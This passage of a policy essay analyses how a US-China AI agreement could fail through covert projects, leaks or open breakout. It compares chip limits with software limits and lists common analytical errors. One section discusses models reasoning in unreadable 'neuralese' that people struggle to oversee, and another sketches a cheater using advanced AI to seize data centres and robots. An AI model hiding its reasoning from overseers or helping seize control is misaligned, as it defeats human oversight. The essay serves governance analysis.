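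Lowering the ceiling would be difficult because companies would resist deleting models worth billions, and a government that meant to cheat could keep a secret copy. Inspectors can verify a cut in chips more easily, so cutting chips would usually be the better response to a leak.

Even without leaks, the margin shrinks if compute keeps growing. In Gan's model, cooperation lasts only while the follower's catch-up time exceeds the delay in responding plus an allowance that depends on the cost of monitoring. In one case with a one-month delay, the catch-up time must be at least 4.5 months, and compute growth reduces it to that minimum after about 31 months. The two governments would have to lower the ceiling or remove chips before then.

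### How other terms change the loss

Most of the other terms that negotiators could choose make one kind of violation less harmful and another more so.

| Term | Less harmful | More harmful |
|---|---|---|
| More chips, little new software | Covert projects | Open breakout |
| New software, no more chips | Open breakout | Covert projects |
| Dismantling chip production | Open breakout | Covert projects that kept their chips |
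| Publishing all research | Misuse of declared data centres | Covert projects |
| Restricting research to cleared staff | Projects by outsiders | Covert projects by the two governments |

Plan A lets AI improve mainly through more chips. Davidson's alternative, in Forethought's critique, is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. Suppose that by 2033 the permitted software progress has halved the year of work that remained. An open breakout would then take about six months, compared with ten days under Plan A's growth in compute. Kokotajlo explained the difference to 80,000 Hours by saying that if the deal collapses, the racers can start building data centres again, but that takes a long time.

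The main drawback is that software leaks. If permitted research made algorithms ten times more efficient and the covert project in the first case copied all the improvements, it would need about three years instead of 16. Davidson would reduce the leaks with better security and the hard-to-copy methods that Plan A favours.

Software progress may also be harder to make safe. With plenty of chips, a company can run a very large model that reasons in readable text. To match it, a smaller model may have to reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. Kokotajlo suspects that much of the danger comes from new designs like this, and that making familiar models bigger adds only a little risk. If a safe method needs ten times as much compute, a company that is adding chips can soon supply it, but the same method would slow a company with a fixed stock of chips tenfold. Davidson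 agrees that this matters a great deal, but thinks people will have to learn to control such systems eventually.

Davidson would still begin with software, because that makes it easier to change course later. If governments can't trust the new designs, they can allow more data centres. If they begin with hardware and then can't enforce the deal, they have to demolish data centres and factories that many people depend on. This is a good argument, but it doesn't account for Kokotajlo's point that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. The choice depends on which violation a government thinks it could stop. A government that trusts its spies more than its leaders' resolve should prefer software scaling. One with good kill switches but poor intelligence should prefer hardware scaling.

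Dismantling chip production would slow an open breakout even more. One critic of Plan A expects that rebuilding the supply chain and training frontier AI again would take 10 to 20 years, so even a response that took five years could arrive in time. A halt that stopped AI training but let chip-makers carry on would make any later race faster, because chips would be cheaper and more plentiful. Supporters of a long halt therefore also want to ban research into more efficient chips.

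The drawback is that a surviving covert project would face little competition. Kokotajlo sees an advantage in letting legal labs continue, since governments could adjust the labs' speed to stay ahead of a suspected covert project. The labs could not speed up much, because the covert project would probably be stealing their methods.

On the other hand, a covert project would have less to seize in a world without advanced chips. Under Plan A, a cheater with a smarter AI could use it to plan how to capture large data centres and an existing robot workforce. After dismantling, the cheater would have to build its own, and other countries would probably notice and bomb them. The loss from late discovery might therefore be smaller, even though late discovery would be more likely.

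Publication involves a similar trade-off, because it helps expose misuse of declared data centres but also helps covert projects. Anyone could also use the new methods to improve models that are already free to download.

One critic would restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, make leaking a serious crime, and station Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese labs. That would slow AI research and keep its results from companies and third countries, but it would do little to stop the two governments from cheating each other. If the labs found a method that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware, both governments would know it, and each could run it in secret. This kind of secrecy suits a state that worries more about proliferation than about its treaty partner. The AI Futures Project would like someone to study "filtered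 transparency", a less complete form of publication, among other variants.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to count detection as a response. In the first case, ignoring the response lag would cut the estimated chance of being late from 43% to 35%. In the open breakout, it would make the agreement look almost safe, because monitors raise the alarm on the first day. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan complains that it details how governments would see all compute use and destroy each other's chips, but includes no procedures for making decisions. Negotiators should agree on decision procedures before they argue about sensors.

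Analysts also go wrong when they use one dangerous threshold for every purpose. The September proposal covers both self-improving AI and biological attacks, but AI may reach those two thresholds years apart. A ceiling that leaves three years before self-improvement might leave no time before a model could help someone make a virus. A government that mainly fears losing its lead has a third threshold, which is its own current AI capability. Each threshold needs its own breakout time and estimate of losses, because one agreement may protect a state well against one danger and poorly against another.

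A third error is to infer a rival's intentions from its capacity. Missing chips are especially easy to misread this way. Kokotajlo warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that, because of smuggling, Beijing may not know where all of China's chips are. It could want a deal and still be unable to prove that it had no secret stock, and Washington would probably assume the worst. It is just as dangerous to accept a negative warning margin because the present government seems trustworthy. One new leader can change a country's intentions, while a response may take years to prepare.

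Governments also forget their own ability to cheat. American officials may calculate that the loss from a covert Chinese project would be tolerable and never ask what China would lose from an American one. They should run the same formula from China's side, using the number of chips the United States could hide and how fast it could break out. If China's expected loss is too high, China will refuse to sign, or will sign and prepare to cheat first. The United States could make China less likely to break the deal by accepting a stricter limit on missing American chips or a smaller American reserve in cold storage.
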